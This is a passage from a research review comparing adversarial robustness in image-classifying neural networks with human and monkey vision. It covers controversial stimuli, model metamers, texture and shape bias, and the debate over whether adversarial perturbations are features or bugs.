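It is debatable whether these people were fooled. If the attack has in effect drawn a cat over the dog, "cat" is a reasonable answer, as it was for some of the CIFAR-10 pictures that no longer fitted their label. Elsayed and colleagues judged this by whether people with plenty of time still named the original object. Gaziv and colleagues didn't allow unlimited time, but they report in the supplement that at a budget of 20, the effect was about as strong at 800 milliseconds as at 200. They present this as a sign that the effect isn't limited to quick glances, but the result also makes it more likely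 that the content had changed.

The warning about pasting in an object, made by researchers including Lee and DiCarlo, applies here too. The blending control doesn't fully address it, because blending spreads a faint second photograph over the whole picture, while pasting concentrates the allowed change in one small area.

None of this affects the comparison between the two kinds of network. The starting photographs were the same for both, as was the limit on how much each could be altered. People ignored the changes generated with the ordinary network, but those generated with the adversarially trained network changed most of their answers.

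### Single neurons in monkeys

Neurons respond to much smaller changes than these. Guo and colleagues implanted electrodes in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects, and recorded from 21 sites. For each site they searched for the permitted change that altered its response most:

sensitivity = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ.

Here r is the site's response to a picture, and σ is the standard deviation of its responses to clean photographs. The team averaged the result over many pictures. Dividing by σ puts the responses of neurons and artificial network units on the same scale.

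Researchers couldn't read gradients from a monkey's neurons, so they fitted a network to recordings of the neurons and attacked that network instead. They showed the altered pictures to the monkey, refitted the network to the new responses, and repeated the cycle over six days. Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons.

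Most neurons in this area respond more strongly to some kinds of object than to others. One site normally responded weakly to dogs, but an L2 change of 2.5 was enough to make it respond to dog pictures as strongly as to the category that produced its strongest response. The average change needed across sites was 4.0. With changes of up to 10, pictures from the categories that normally produced the weakest responses led to 310 spikes a second on average, compared with 216 for pictures from the categories that produced the strongest. Changes of size 1 also altered the responses, although people asked to spot changes of that size were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

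Guo and colleagues asked how primate vision can seem so robust if its neurons are so sensitive. They suggest that either recognition is less robust than people think, or the brain corrects the errors of individual neurons by combining many of them. In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply that there is no paradox unless the brain represents an object's category with only a few neurons, because a system can be robust even if its parts are not. For example, if a decision depended on the average of 1,000 equally active neurons, tripling the activity of one would raise the average by 0.2%. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the pictures did not fool the monkey, which the experiment didn't test.

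Later work shows that an attack can single out a few neurons. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from about ten sites at a time in three monkeys. Overnight they fitted a model to the recordings, then designed image changes to raise activity at chosen sites without affecting the others. One site fired between 54 and 294 spikes a second in response to clean pictures, but averaged 514 when targeted, while the other sites usually changed very little. The researchers call the image changes nearly imperceptible. A large response in one neuron is therefore weak evidence that the animal sees a different object.

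### Why nobody can attack a person directly

PGD needs a new gradient at every step, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo took between 200 and 2,000 steps for each picture, depending on how large a change they allowed. A person gives only one answer per viewing, and no gradient. Estimating a gradient by changing each of the 150,528 pixel values in turn and asking the person again would take almost 42 hours per step, at one second per trial. It would fail anyway, because changing one pixel value hardly ever changes someone's answer.

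Experiments on people therefore show only how well they resist perturbations designed to fool machines, and an attack designed for people might affect them more. Elsayed and colleagues leave open two explanations for why people did so well with unlimited time. Feedback within the brain may make human vision fundamentally more robust, or people may still be vulnerable to attacks that can't be found using networks without feedback.

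The monkey experiments show that the design of an attack can strongly influence its effect. With the budget fixed at 1, the measured effect on the neurons was 2.7 times as large on the sixth day as on the second, because the fitted model had improved. Anyone who stopped on the second day would have greatly overestimated the neurons' robustness. Even the 2025 model, fitted to the same animal's neurons the day before, predicted larger effects than it achieved.

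Evidence from human brains is more limited. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) uses existing brain scans of people looking at photographs, and notes that the effect of targeted noise patterns on real brain responses is unknown. The experiments on naming and choosing average over many people, so they can't show whether a change that affects one person also affects another. Nobody has tailored an attack to an individual's vision.

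A fair comparison therefore also tests the machine on perturbations designed to fool a different network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested theirs on a second network with the same design and training but a different random start. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted this network. But the second network is much more similar to the attacked network than a person is, so the factor of two could come from more robust human vision, an attack poorly suited to people, or both.

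### A shared sensitivity or a difference in kind?

To make the human experiments easier to compare, the third column gives each experiment's limit on image changes in brightness steps. The conversion treats the change as if the attack had spread it evenly over all pixel values.

| Experiment | Networks attacked | Change | People's task | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten, mostly with ordinary training | 32 | Choose one of two names after a brief glimpse | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped changes |
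| Veerabadran and colleagues | Several | 2 | Choose the more cat-like of two copies, with no time limit | 52% choose as predicted (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | One with ordinary training | About 20 | Choose one of nine animals after 200 ms | Almost none |
| Gaziv and colleagues | One with adversarial training | About 20 | Choose one of nine animals after 200 ms | About 90% no longer name the original; 60% choose the target (chance 11%) |

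Changes made to fool ordinary networks influenced people in the 2018 experiment but hardly at all in Gaziv and colleagues' study. These results do not necessarily conflict, since the 2018 attack allowed larger changes to the images, targeted ten networks and imitated the retina. Participants in the 2018 experiment also saw the pictures for less time and chose between only two answers.

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that both people and networks are sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in photographs. Zhou and Firestone had already argued, from people's guesses about machine labels, that people and networks rely on some of the same image features. The cat-or-truck experiment is the best evidence for this view, because people's choices followed the category the attack targeted. The effect isn't limited to one network design, since perturbations from convolutional networks and from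 vision transformers both biased people. In a direct comparison, people more often judged the transformer's version closer to the target category. The transformer's perturbations also followed the edges of objects more closely.

However, the effect on people is small, and their responses match those of networks only weakly. Across individual images, the rank correlation between people's bias and that of a network not used in the attack was between 0.13 and 0.29. Dujmović and colleagues found that people seldom agreed with the machine label, even when several networks had confidently given an image the same one. By the earlier calculation, the network detected the signal in the altered omelettes on about 18 times as many trials as people did. The adversarial signal can outweigh the object itself in a network's classification, but changes this small only bias people's choices when the object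 is irrelevant to the choice.

Whether people and machines differ in kind here depends partly on which network is compared with people. An ordinary network changes its answer under perturbations that don't change people's answers, and for naming objects it is fair to call that a difference in kind. With an adversarially trained network, the difference shrinks to about a factor of two in the size of the perturbation, which looks more like a difference of degree. But that estimate includes perturbation budgets large enough to redraw part of the picture. The experiments haven't shown that most people, given time to look, can be made to misname a picture that still plainly shows the original object.

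## Does a machine that resists attack categorise images as people do?

A network that resists attack doesn't necessarily draw the boundaries between categories where people do. In a 2026 experiment, leading robust networks confidently put images in one category when most people put them in another. Adversarial training seems to bring networks somewhat closer to people, but among adversarially trained networks, those with higher robust accuracy have not reliably agreed more with people.

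### Why one might expect it, and why it need not follow

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore, so one might expect it to learn the features people use. Some evidence supports this. Perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks change people's answers far more often than those computed on ordinary networks. Linsley and colleagues found a trade-off in which attacks on networks that were harder to fool tended to miss the parts of a picture people rely on. Adversarially trained networks were a partial exception. Fooling them took large changes, and these coincided moderately well with those parts, although the networks were relatively inaccurate.

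Adversarial training constrains a network's classifications only close to its training images. With the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 and images of 224 by 224 pixels, an attack can move an image an L2 distance of at most about 6, compared with about 130 between two unrelated photographs. If a photograph of a lion is gradually blended into one of a ship, the blend leaves the range covered by training around the lion within the first 5% of the transition and enters the range around the ship only in the last 5%. Reznik and colleagues argue that the training objective does not directly specify where the category boundary should lie in between.

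Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) had also argued, in *Controversial stimuli*, that testing whether a network is stable when an image changes within a fixed limit is a convenient substitute for asking whether people would still give the image the same name. A network can be stable within a large limit and still confidently name images that mean nothing to people.

### Making two models disagree

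Golan and colleagues wanted to test models on images very unlike those they were trained on, without assuming a correct label. They used controversial stimuli, which are images that two models confidently label differently. The models can't both match a person's answer, so every answer counts against at least one of them.

To find such images, they gave each candidate a score. For models A and B and categories a and b, it is

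c = min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) },

where p_A(a) is the probability, according to model A, that the image contains a. Suppose A gives "cat" 0.95 and "horse" 0.02, while B gives "horse" 0.90 and "cat" 0.05. The four terms are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.95, so the score is 0.90. If B gave the same probabilities as A, the score would fall to 0.02. The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient of the score, and the team counted a result of at least 0.75 as controversial.

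They used this method on seven CIFAR-10 models and asked 60 people to rate how likely it was that each category was present in each image. When both models in a pair had ordinary training, people saw no recognisable object in the images. When an adversarially trained network was set against an ordinary one, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. Across all the images, the two adversarially trained networks ranked second and third at predicting people's ratings, though no model reached the noise ceiling.

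Setting two robust networks against each other often produced unrecognisable images too. Reznik and colleagues point out that this is a less direct test of category boundaries, because classifiers are trained to tell one kind of object from another, not objects from non-objects. Their own experiment therefore used images with object-like forms.

### The 2026 experiment

Reznik and colleagues restricted the search to images that BigGAN can produce. BigGAN is an image generator trained on ImageNet, and it turns 128 random numbers and a set of category weights into a picture. For each stimulus, the team chose two of four robust ImageNet networks (ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L) and gave each a different target category, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. A search program then adjusted the 128 numbers and the weights of the two categories to maximise

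log p₁(lion) + log p₂(race car).

This sum approaches its maximum of zero only when each network is almost certain of its own target. In each of up to 500 rounds, the program tried 22 candidates and shifted its search towards the better ones. It used only the networks' output probabilities, so a defence that hides gradients would not have blocked it.

The study used four animal categories (indigo bird, tailed frog, golden retriever and lion) and four vehicle categories (container ship, garbage truck, race car and military plane). These eight categories give 56 ordered pairs, and the four networks form six pairs. The team ran at least eight searches for each combination and kept the three most controversial images, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

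They recruited 64 people online and excluded four after quality checks. Each of the remaining 60 judged 168 images with no time limit, and ten people saw each image. Participants chose between the two target categories and marked their choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often different predictors matched an individual's choice. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

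| Predictor | Images | Agreement with individual people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Made to target that network | 48.6 to 51.3 |
| Majority of the nine other people | The same images | 85.0 to 86.8 |
| Each of the four networks | Made to target two of the other three | 64.6 to 72.0 |
| 17 further robust networks | All 1,008 | 60.7 to 73.2 (average 67.3) |
| One other person | All 1,008 | 81.3 (average) |

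Ambiguous images don't explain the low scores of the targeted networks. On images that all ten people named alike, those networks agreed with people 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks matched their choice 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched it at least 92.6% of the time. On a measure that also took account of confidence, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly (0.10 and 0.15, where 1 would be perfect), and the two transformers showed no reliable match.

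### Did the choice of images decide the result?

An obvious objection is that the team selected the images because they made the networks disagree. This matters a great deal for the targeted networks. For each image, two of them give opposite answers and a person has to pick one of those answers, so every choice agrees with exactly one of the two. Average agreement across the four targeted networks therefore has to be about 50%, however closely they resemble people, and the four scores do average 50.0%.

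The selection did not determine how that agreement would be divided among the networks. If one network had human-like boundaries, people would have sided with it against the other three. Reznik and colleagues simulated this for each network in turn by generating artificial answers from its predictions, with about as much disagreement as they had found among real participants. On its own targeted images, each network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers generated from it. By the arithmetic above, the other three would have averaged about 38%.

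A network that categorised images as people do would therefore have stood out, and none did. But the simulation doesn't show how far the four networks are from people. Four networks that rarely departed from human judgement could also score 50% each on images found by searching for those departures. The targeted images do establish that such departures exist, including on images people name unanimously.

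The 17 additional networks are better evidence of the size of the gap because the team did not use them to make or select any images. They agreed with individual people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Guessing would produce 50% agreement, and the networks exceeded that by a little over half as much as people did.

This comparison still favours people to some extent. The search looked for images on which robust networks disagree, and nobody can run the same search on two particular people. Reznik and colleagues accept that individuals may have hidden peculiarities. The 14-point gap therefore applies to images that are unusually difficult for robust networks, and it could be much smaller on everyday photographs.

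The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. So the networks don't seem to share a single non-human way of categorising these images, and many of their disagreements with people are probably specific to one network.

Robust accuracy did not track agreement with people either. The team correlated each of two measures of agreement with network size, accuracy on clean pictures and accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. The six rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant. With only 17 networks, though, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to reach significance, so the test could have missed a moderate link.

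All 21 networks in the study were adversarially trained. Without an undefended network for comparison, the results can't show whether this training moved their boundaries towards people's. The earlier CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that it helps, but the 2026 experiment shows that it isn't enough to make the boundaries match.

### Images that a network treats as equivalent

A robust network gives the same label to images that look the same to people, but it may also treat images as the same when they look different to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They used model metamers, which are artificial images that produce nearly the same activity inside a network as a particular photograph does.

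To make a metamer, the team recorded a network's activations for the photograph at a chosen stage of processing. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the image produced matching activations. In networks that process an image in one direction only, every later stage also matches, including the final label. The team accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of two randomly chosen images match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

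People then assigned the metamers to one of 16 categories. For all ten ordinarily trained vision networks first tested, people recognised fewer metamers as the team matched later stages, and were close to guessing by the last ones. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognise.

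Adversarial training made networks' metamers easier for people to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size had no comparable benefit, so the improvement came specifically from the adversarial changes. But for every network tested, people still found late-stage metamers harder to recognise than photographs, even with only 16 options to choose from.

More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, the rank correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.73, but this came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. As in the 2026 experiment, the sample was too small to rule out a modest link.

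Two modified versions of AlexNet also show that similarly robust models can differ in how recognisable their metamers are to people. One filters out fine detail before reducing the resolution, and the other begins with a stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. They resisted attack about equally well in the team's tests, but people found metamers from the filtering version much easier to recognise. This advantage appeared mainly at intermediate stages and was small at the final ones.

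Metamers that people couldn't recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks too. This fits the low agreement among the 17 robust networks, and suggests that each network ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. People might have metamers of their own, which nobody can currently generate. Feather and colleagues doubt this explains the difference between people and networks, because changes in training and design greatly reduced the networks' peculiarities. That shows a recognition system can have fewer peculiarities, but it doesn't show that human vision has fewer.

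### When the object disappears but the label stays

A reverse adversarial example has a large, visible change that ruins the image for people but leaves the network's answer as it was. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, states the two conditions as

D(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y.

The altered image x′ must be at least a distance ε from the original x, and the network f must still give it the correct label y. The attack follows the gradient that lowers the loss for that label. Whenever the image comes closer to the original than ε, the attack moves it back out, whereas PGD moves an image back in when it gets too far from the original.

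Borji attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to about 16 in L2 distance. A change of 16, spread evenly, would shift each pixel value by about 74 brightness steps. It is roughly nine times the largest L2 change that the standard 8/255 budget allows. The network still gave the correct label, with confidence close to 1, as the objects turned into coloured noise.

The main evidence that the images had become hard to recognise came from VGG-11, a separately trained network used as a stand-in for people. Its accuracy fell from 93% on clean pictures to 48.5% at the largest change. This is weak evidence about people, because one network's failure to classify an image made for another may only mean that the attack doesn't carry over. Borji acknowledges this problem for ImageNet pictures, where VGG-11's score fell almost to chance. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with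 captions, correctly named only 24% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 pictures and 33% of the ImageNet ones, but this is also indirect evidence about people.

The human check had only five participants, who made 260 judgements. They named 85% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, 63% at a distance of 5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16. At 16, they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. Both figures for 16 come from 12 judgements, but the difference from the network's answers is too large to be sampling error.

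Random noise of the same size had nearly the same effect on the participants, who named 5% of those pictures at a distance of 16. Any change that large may therefore make a tiny picture unreadable. The attack is unusual because it found one that did not alter the network's answer.

Adversarial training gave no protection by Borji's measure. A network that classified 45% of pictures correctly under PGD kept its original label on every picture under the reverse attack. We would expect this if adversarial training constrains a network's answers only for images close to natural ones. The experiment didn't test whether people could recognise those pictures, because its five participants saw only images computed against the undefended ResNet-18. An attack that strengthens the correct label in an adversarially trained network might add features that people can recognise, as attacks on such networks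 have done in other experiments.

### Are more human-like networks more secure?

Human-like networks might be more robust, even if robust networks aren't always human-like. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* by comparing 118 models' scores on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks with their accuracy under AutoAttack. The benchmarks measure similarity to recordings from the visual cortex, similarity to human behaviour, and performance on engineering tests such as recognising distorted pictures.

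Average scores predicted robustness only weakly. Similarity to brain recordings accounted for at most 13% of the differences in robust accuracy between models. Similarity to human behaviour accounted for 7.1% at the smallest attack budget and had no statistically significant relationship with robust accuracy at the two larger ones. Many individual behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with robustness at those budgets. The engineering tests accounted for the most, up to 27%.

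Some of the best individual predictors of robustness were tests using pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. By Hoak and colleagues' own definitions, a high score on these tests means that a model goes by shape, so the correlation links shape with robustness, although they describe the tests in places as measuring a preference for texture. Other strong predictors measured how well a model matched brain responses to natural textures. The 106 benchmarks and three budgets gave 318 correlations, some of which would have been high by chance.

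The attacks were also very weak, with budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. Hoak and colleagues chose these budgets so that the models' accuracies would differ, since a stronger attack would reduce most undefended networks to zero accuracy. The results therefore describe differences among mostly fragile models, and may not apply at the usual ImageNet budget, which is at least four times as large.

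The team excluded seven networks with a front end modelled on the primary visual cortex because AutoAttack could not run on them. They suspect that earlier tests overestimated how robust such networks are. If they are right, the two AlexNet variants in the metamer study may not have been equally robust after all.

### Do generative classifiers come closer?

Most of the networks discussed so far are discriminative: they learn only to map pictures to labels. A generative classifier models what pictures in each category look like and chooses the category that best accounts for a given picture. This might give it more sensible category boundaries in regions that adversarial training doesn't cover.

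Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, built such classifiers from text-to-image generators. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Classification takes four steps:

1. Add random noise to the test picture.
2. Have the generator remove the noise, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog".
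3. Measure the squared distance between the result and the original picture.
4. Repeat for every category and for different amounts of noise, then choose the category with the smallest weighted average distance.

A third generator, Parti, directly computes how likely the picture is under each prompt. The team compared all three with people and other models on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. In the table, shape bias is the share of answers that match an object's shape, out of those that match either its shape or a conflicting texture. People have an average shape bias of 96%.

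| Model | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen (generative) | 99 | 71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion (generative) | 93 | 69 | 0.26 |
| Parti (generative) | 92 | 58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP with 80 prompts | 57 | 71 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 87 | 80 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21 | 56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 trained and tested with diffusion noise | 78 | 43 | 0.18 |

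Imagen made the most human-like errors of any model tested, but its errors matched people's much less closely than people's errors matched each other's. The generative approach can't fully explain this result, because Parti, which is also generative, scored below both CLIP and ViT-22B. The models also differed in size, training data and how they processed text, and most of the differences in error consistency (κ) are only a few hundredths.

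The last row of the table suggests that noise may account for much of the shape bias. Noise hides fine texture more than overall shape, and adding it to an ordinary ResNet-50 raised its shape bias from 21% to 78%. But its accuracy and error consistency both fell, so its errors did not become more human-like even though its preference for shape did.

Controversial stimuli test boundaries more directly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Golan and colleagues, a hybrid model trained both to classify pictures and to model their distribution best predicted people's ratings overall. On the controversial images alone, it was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks. It outperformed them on ordinary photographs, but a conventional network did better still.

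Reznik and colleagues say that whether generative classifiers have more human-like boundaries at the scale of ImageNet has yet to be tested. The test would take a lot of computation, since a diffusion classifier has to reconstruct the picture at least once for every category it considers.

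## Why are machines more fragile, and does human-like visual training help?

Image classifiers are fragile partly because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people can't see. Imitating an infant's poor eyesight early in training makes a network more reliant on shape and less sensitive to ordinary image damage. There is little evidence so far that this training protects against a determined attacker.

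### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

The linear account explains how many small changes add up, but not why a network gives weight to patterns that people ignore. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these patterns carry real information about the category. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two categories, coded y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

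E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over all pictures. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the correct label on unaltered images but not on images changed by an attacker. Suppose pixel values in cat pictures average 0.01 above some midpoint and those in dog pictures 0.01 below it, while each value also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. Nobody would notice the difference. But averaging over 3,072 values shrinks the random variation to 0.2/√3,072 ≈ 0.0036, so the average falls on the correct side of the midpoint more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can lower every value in a cat picture by 0.031. This moves the expected average from 0.01 above the midpoint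 to 0.021 below it, so the same feature now indicates "dog".

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took the CIFAR-10 training pictures and gave each a wrong label by a fixed rule, such as "deer" for every cat.
2. They attacked each picture so that an ordinary network gave it the wrong label. The L2 budget was 0.5, or about two brightness steps if spread evenly.
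3. They trained a new network on the altered pictures with their wrong labels.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

A network that learned what people see in this training set would label ordinary cats "deer" and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a normally trained network. With randomly chosen wrong labels, the score was 63.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the same method scored 64.4% with the original wrong labels and 87.9% with random ones.

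The perturbations must therefore have carried patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of deer. This helps explain why an attack made for one network can fool another, since networks trained separately on similar data can pick up the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures, and transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

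One worry is that the perturbations leaked a little visible content. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate this with a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With random labels, the feature is initially unrelated to the label. An attack that can shift it by 0.1 towards the assigned label creates a weak relation, which a network might learn from. The fixed rule prevents this because a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of at least +0.9, so the visible feature still indicates "cat". The 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the higher score from random labels.

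Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the experiment is a special case of learning from a model's errors. He trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it too learned to classify ordinary pictures. Engstrom and colleagues think the same process is at work in both experiments. If a mediocre network calls a horse on grass a "frog" because of the green background, a second network trained on that label will learn to associate green with frogs, and that association is often correct. Wallace's result makes the finding less strange, but the pictures must still contain informative patterns for the network to learn.

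### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

Other attacks exploit peculiarities of a single network. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) changed PGD to seek perturbations that fooled the target network but left ten other networks, trained from different random starts, with the correct answer. He then repeated the mislabelling experiment. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10, and the last column shows how often the new network relied on the visible object and gave it the false label from training, for example by calling an ordinary cat a "deer".

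| Attack used on the training pictures | Also fools a fresh network | New network names ordinary pictures correctly | New network follows the false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, L2 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's attack still fooled its target about 99% of the time, but it rarely transferred, and the new network trained on its images learned nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that the result strengthens the link between such features and transfer. They also said that networks trained on the Engstrom team's fixed-rule pictures relied more on the hidden patterns than on the visible objects. In Nakkiran's run with L∞ attacks, the visible objects had more influence, so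 this preference depends on how the perturbations are made.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no hidden patterns to exploit. His pictures were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of them had the wrong label. A rule based on overall brightness would still classify them correctly after changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to +1. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but after it had memorised nearly all 10,000 pictures, including the mislabelled ones, changes of 0.01 could make it misclassify them.

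In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind of weakness is. They first repeated the original experiment and got similar scores (33.4% with the fixed rule and 62.0% with random labels). They then attacked a CIFAR-10 network and showed the altered pictures to four copies of it, trained from different random starts. If the copies' answers also shifted substantially, they took this as a sign that the attack had changed real patterns in the data. If the answers barely shifted, the attack had probably found a bug in one network. The table gives the share of successful attacks that shifted the copies' answers less than a tenth as much as swapping in a clean picture of the other category would.

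| Budget | Ordinary network (%) | Adversarially trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5 |

At the standard budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on the ordinary network changed patterns that its copies also used. Bugs matter more for weak attacks, and their effects are easier to undo. After random flips, small rotations and other routine changes, 86% of pictures made with Nakkiran's method went back to their correct label, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the false one.

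One weakness of the method is that copies with the same design and training data could share a flaw that isn't a pattern in the data. Still, results from a technique that smooths out a network's bugs support the same conclusion. The technique reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at about three brightness steps. Adversarial training raised that average to about 13 steps.

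### Are these features real?

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust patterns from the data. They started with unrelated pictures and adjusted them until an adversarially trained network responded to each as it did to a chosen training picture. A network trained normally on the adjusted pictures had some resistance to attack, which suggested that the data were a main source of the problem. That resistance was limited in Crawford and colleagues' version, where such a network's accuracy under attack was 42.2% at 3/255 and only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

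Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether the non-robust patterns should be called features. They built training sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then trained networks on them using one method with labels and three self-supervised methods, in which the network learns without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They then trained a simple linear classifier on what each network had learned. On CIFAR-10, robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy that unaltered pictures gave with every method, while non-robust features gave only 31% with the worst method.

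They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training, much like a meaningless mark that appears on every picture of a category. But they extracted those features from networks trained with labels, so a poor result with other methods isn't surprising. Networks trained in other ways may have non-robust features of their own. For a classifier trained with labels, the patterns are useful enough to explain the attacks, whether we call them features or shortcuts.

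*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many of the features adversarial changes exploit are small parts of what people also use, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. A person who sees faint traces of whiskers on a truck can still recognize the truck from the rest of it, but a network that gives the whiskers too much weight may misclassify it.

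### Texture and shape

The best-known difference between how networks and people recognize objects is that networks tend to rely on texture and people on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The images were made with style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture in the textures of another. ResNet-50 classified a close-up of elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence. When a cat was given the same skin, people went by the shape and saw a cat, but the network still labeled it "Indian elephant" (63.9%), followed by "indri", a kind of lemur (26.4%), and "black swan" (9.6%).

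Shape bias summarises the results over many such images, but it excludes answers that match neither object. If a network gave 90 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 900 others on 1,000 images, its shape bias would be 90%, even though it recognised neither object in most of them.

Geirhos and Michaelis then trained the same kind of network on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with each picture's textures replaced. Because texture no longer predicted the label, the network learned to rely on shape. So the network's design does not force it to prefer texture. It learns that preference from photographs in which texture is a reliable clue, which fits the argument about predictive patterns. But a network that relies on shape does not necessarily see as people do. Feather and colleagues found that training on altered textures did not make a network's metamers any easier for people to recognise.

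### Fine and coarse detail

People and networks may also differ in the spatial frequencies they use. Low frequencies are the broad areas of light and dark in a picture, and high frequencies are its fine detail. An extreme high-frequency pattern is a checkerboard that alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by eight brightness steps. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels removes the checkerboard but leaves a photo of a panda recognisable. A network that responds to detail this fine can change its answer because of a pattern that people largely overlook.

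Bartoldson and colleagues write that people use only some of the frequencies that networks use, citing Subramanian and others (2023). They suggest that this overlap helps explain why images that trick robust networks can also trick people. Researchers can measure such differences by adding noise to one narrow frequency band at a time and seeing whose accuracy falls. Engstrom and colleagues discuss a demonstration that networks can learn to classify pictures from their high frequencies alone. The demonstration shows that fine detail contains useful information, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary network depends on that detail.

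Removing fine detail from images leaves networks vulnerable, so fine detail can't be the whole problem. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested networks protected by JPEG compression, which discards mainly fine detail. These networks scored only about 20% under the fast gradient sign method and about 10% under PGD. An attacker can also shift the perturbation to coarser patterns, which this kind of filtering does not remove.

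### A developmental visual diet

A newborn can't see fine detail, faint contrasts or much colour, whereas a network usually trains on sharp photographs from the start. Poor early vision may be useful. Children born with cataracts can have lasting difficulty recognising how the parts of an object are arranged, even after surgeons remove the cataracts. One proposed reason is that they missed part of the period when vision normally improves gradually.

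Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, compiled decades of measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and turned them into a schedule for altering a network's training pictures. The network receives human-like input but can't choose what it sees or when, so the experiment tests the effect of visual experience, not of interaction.

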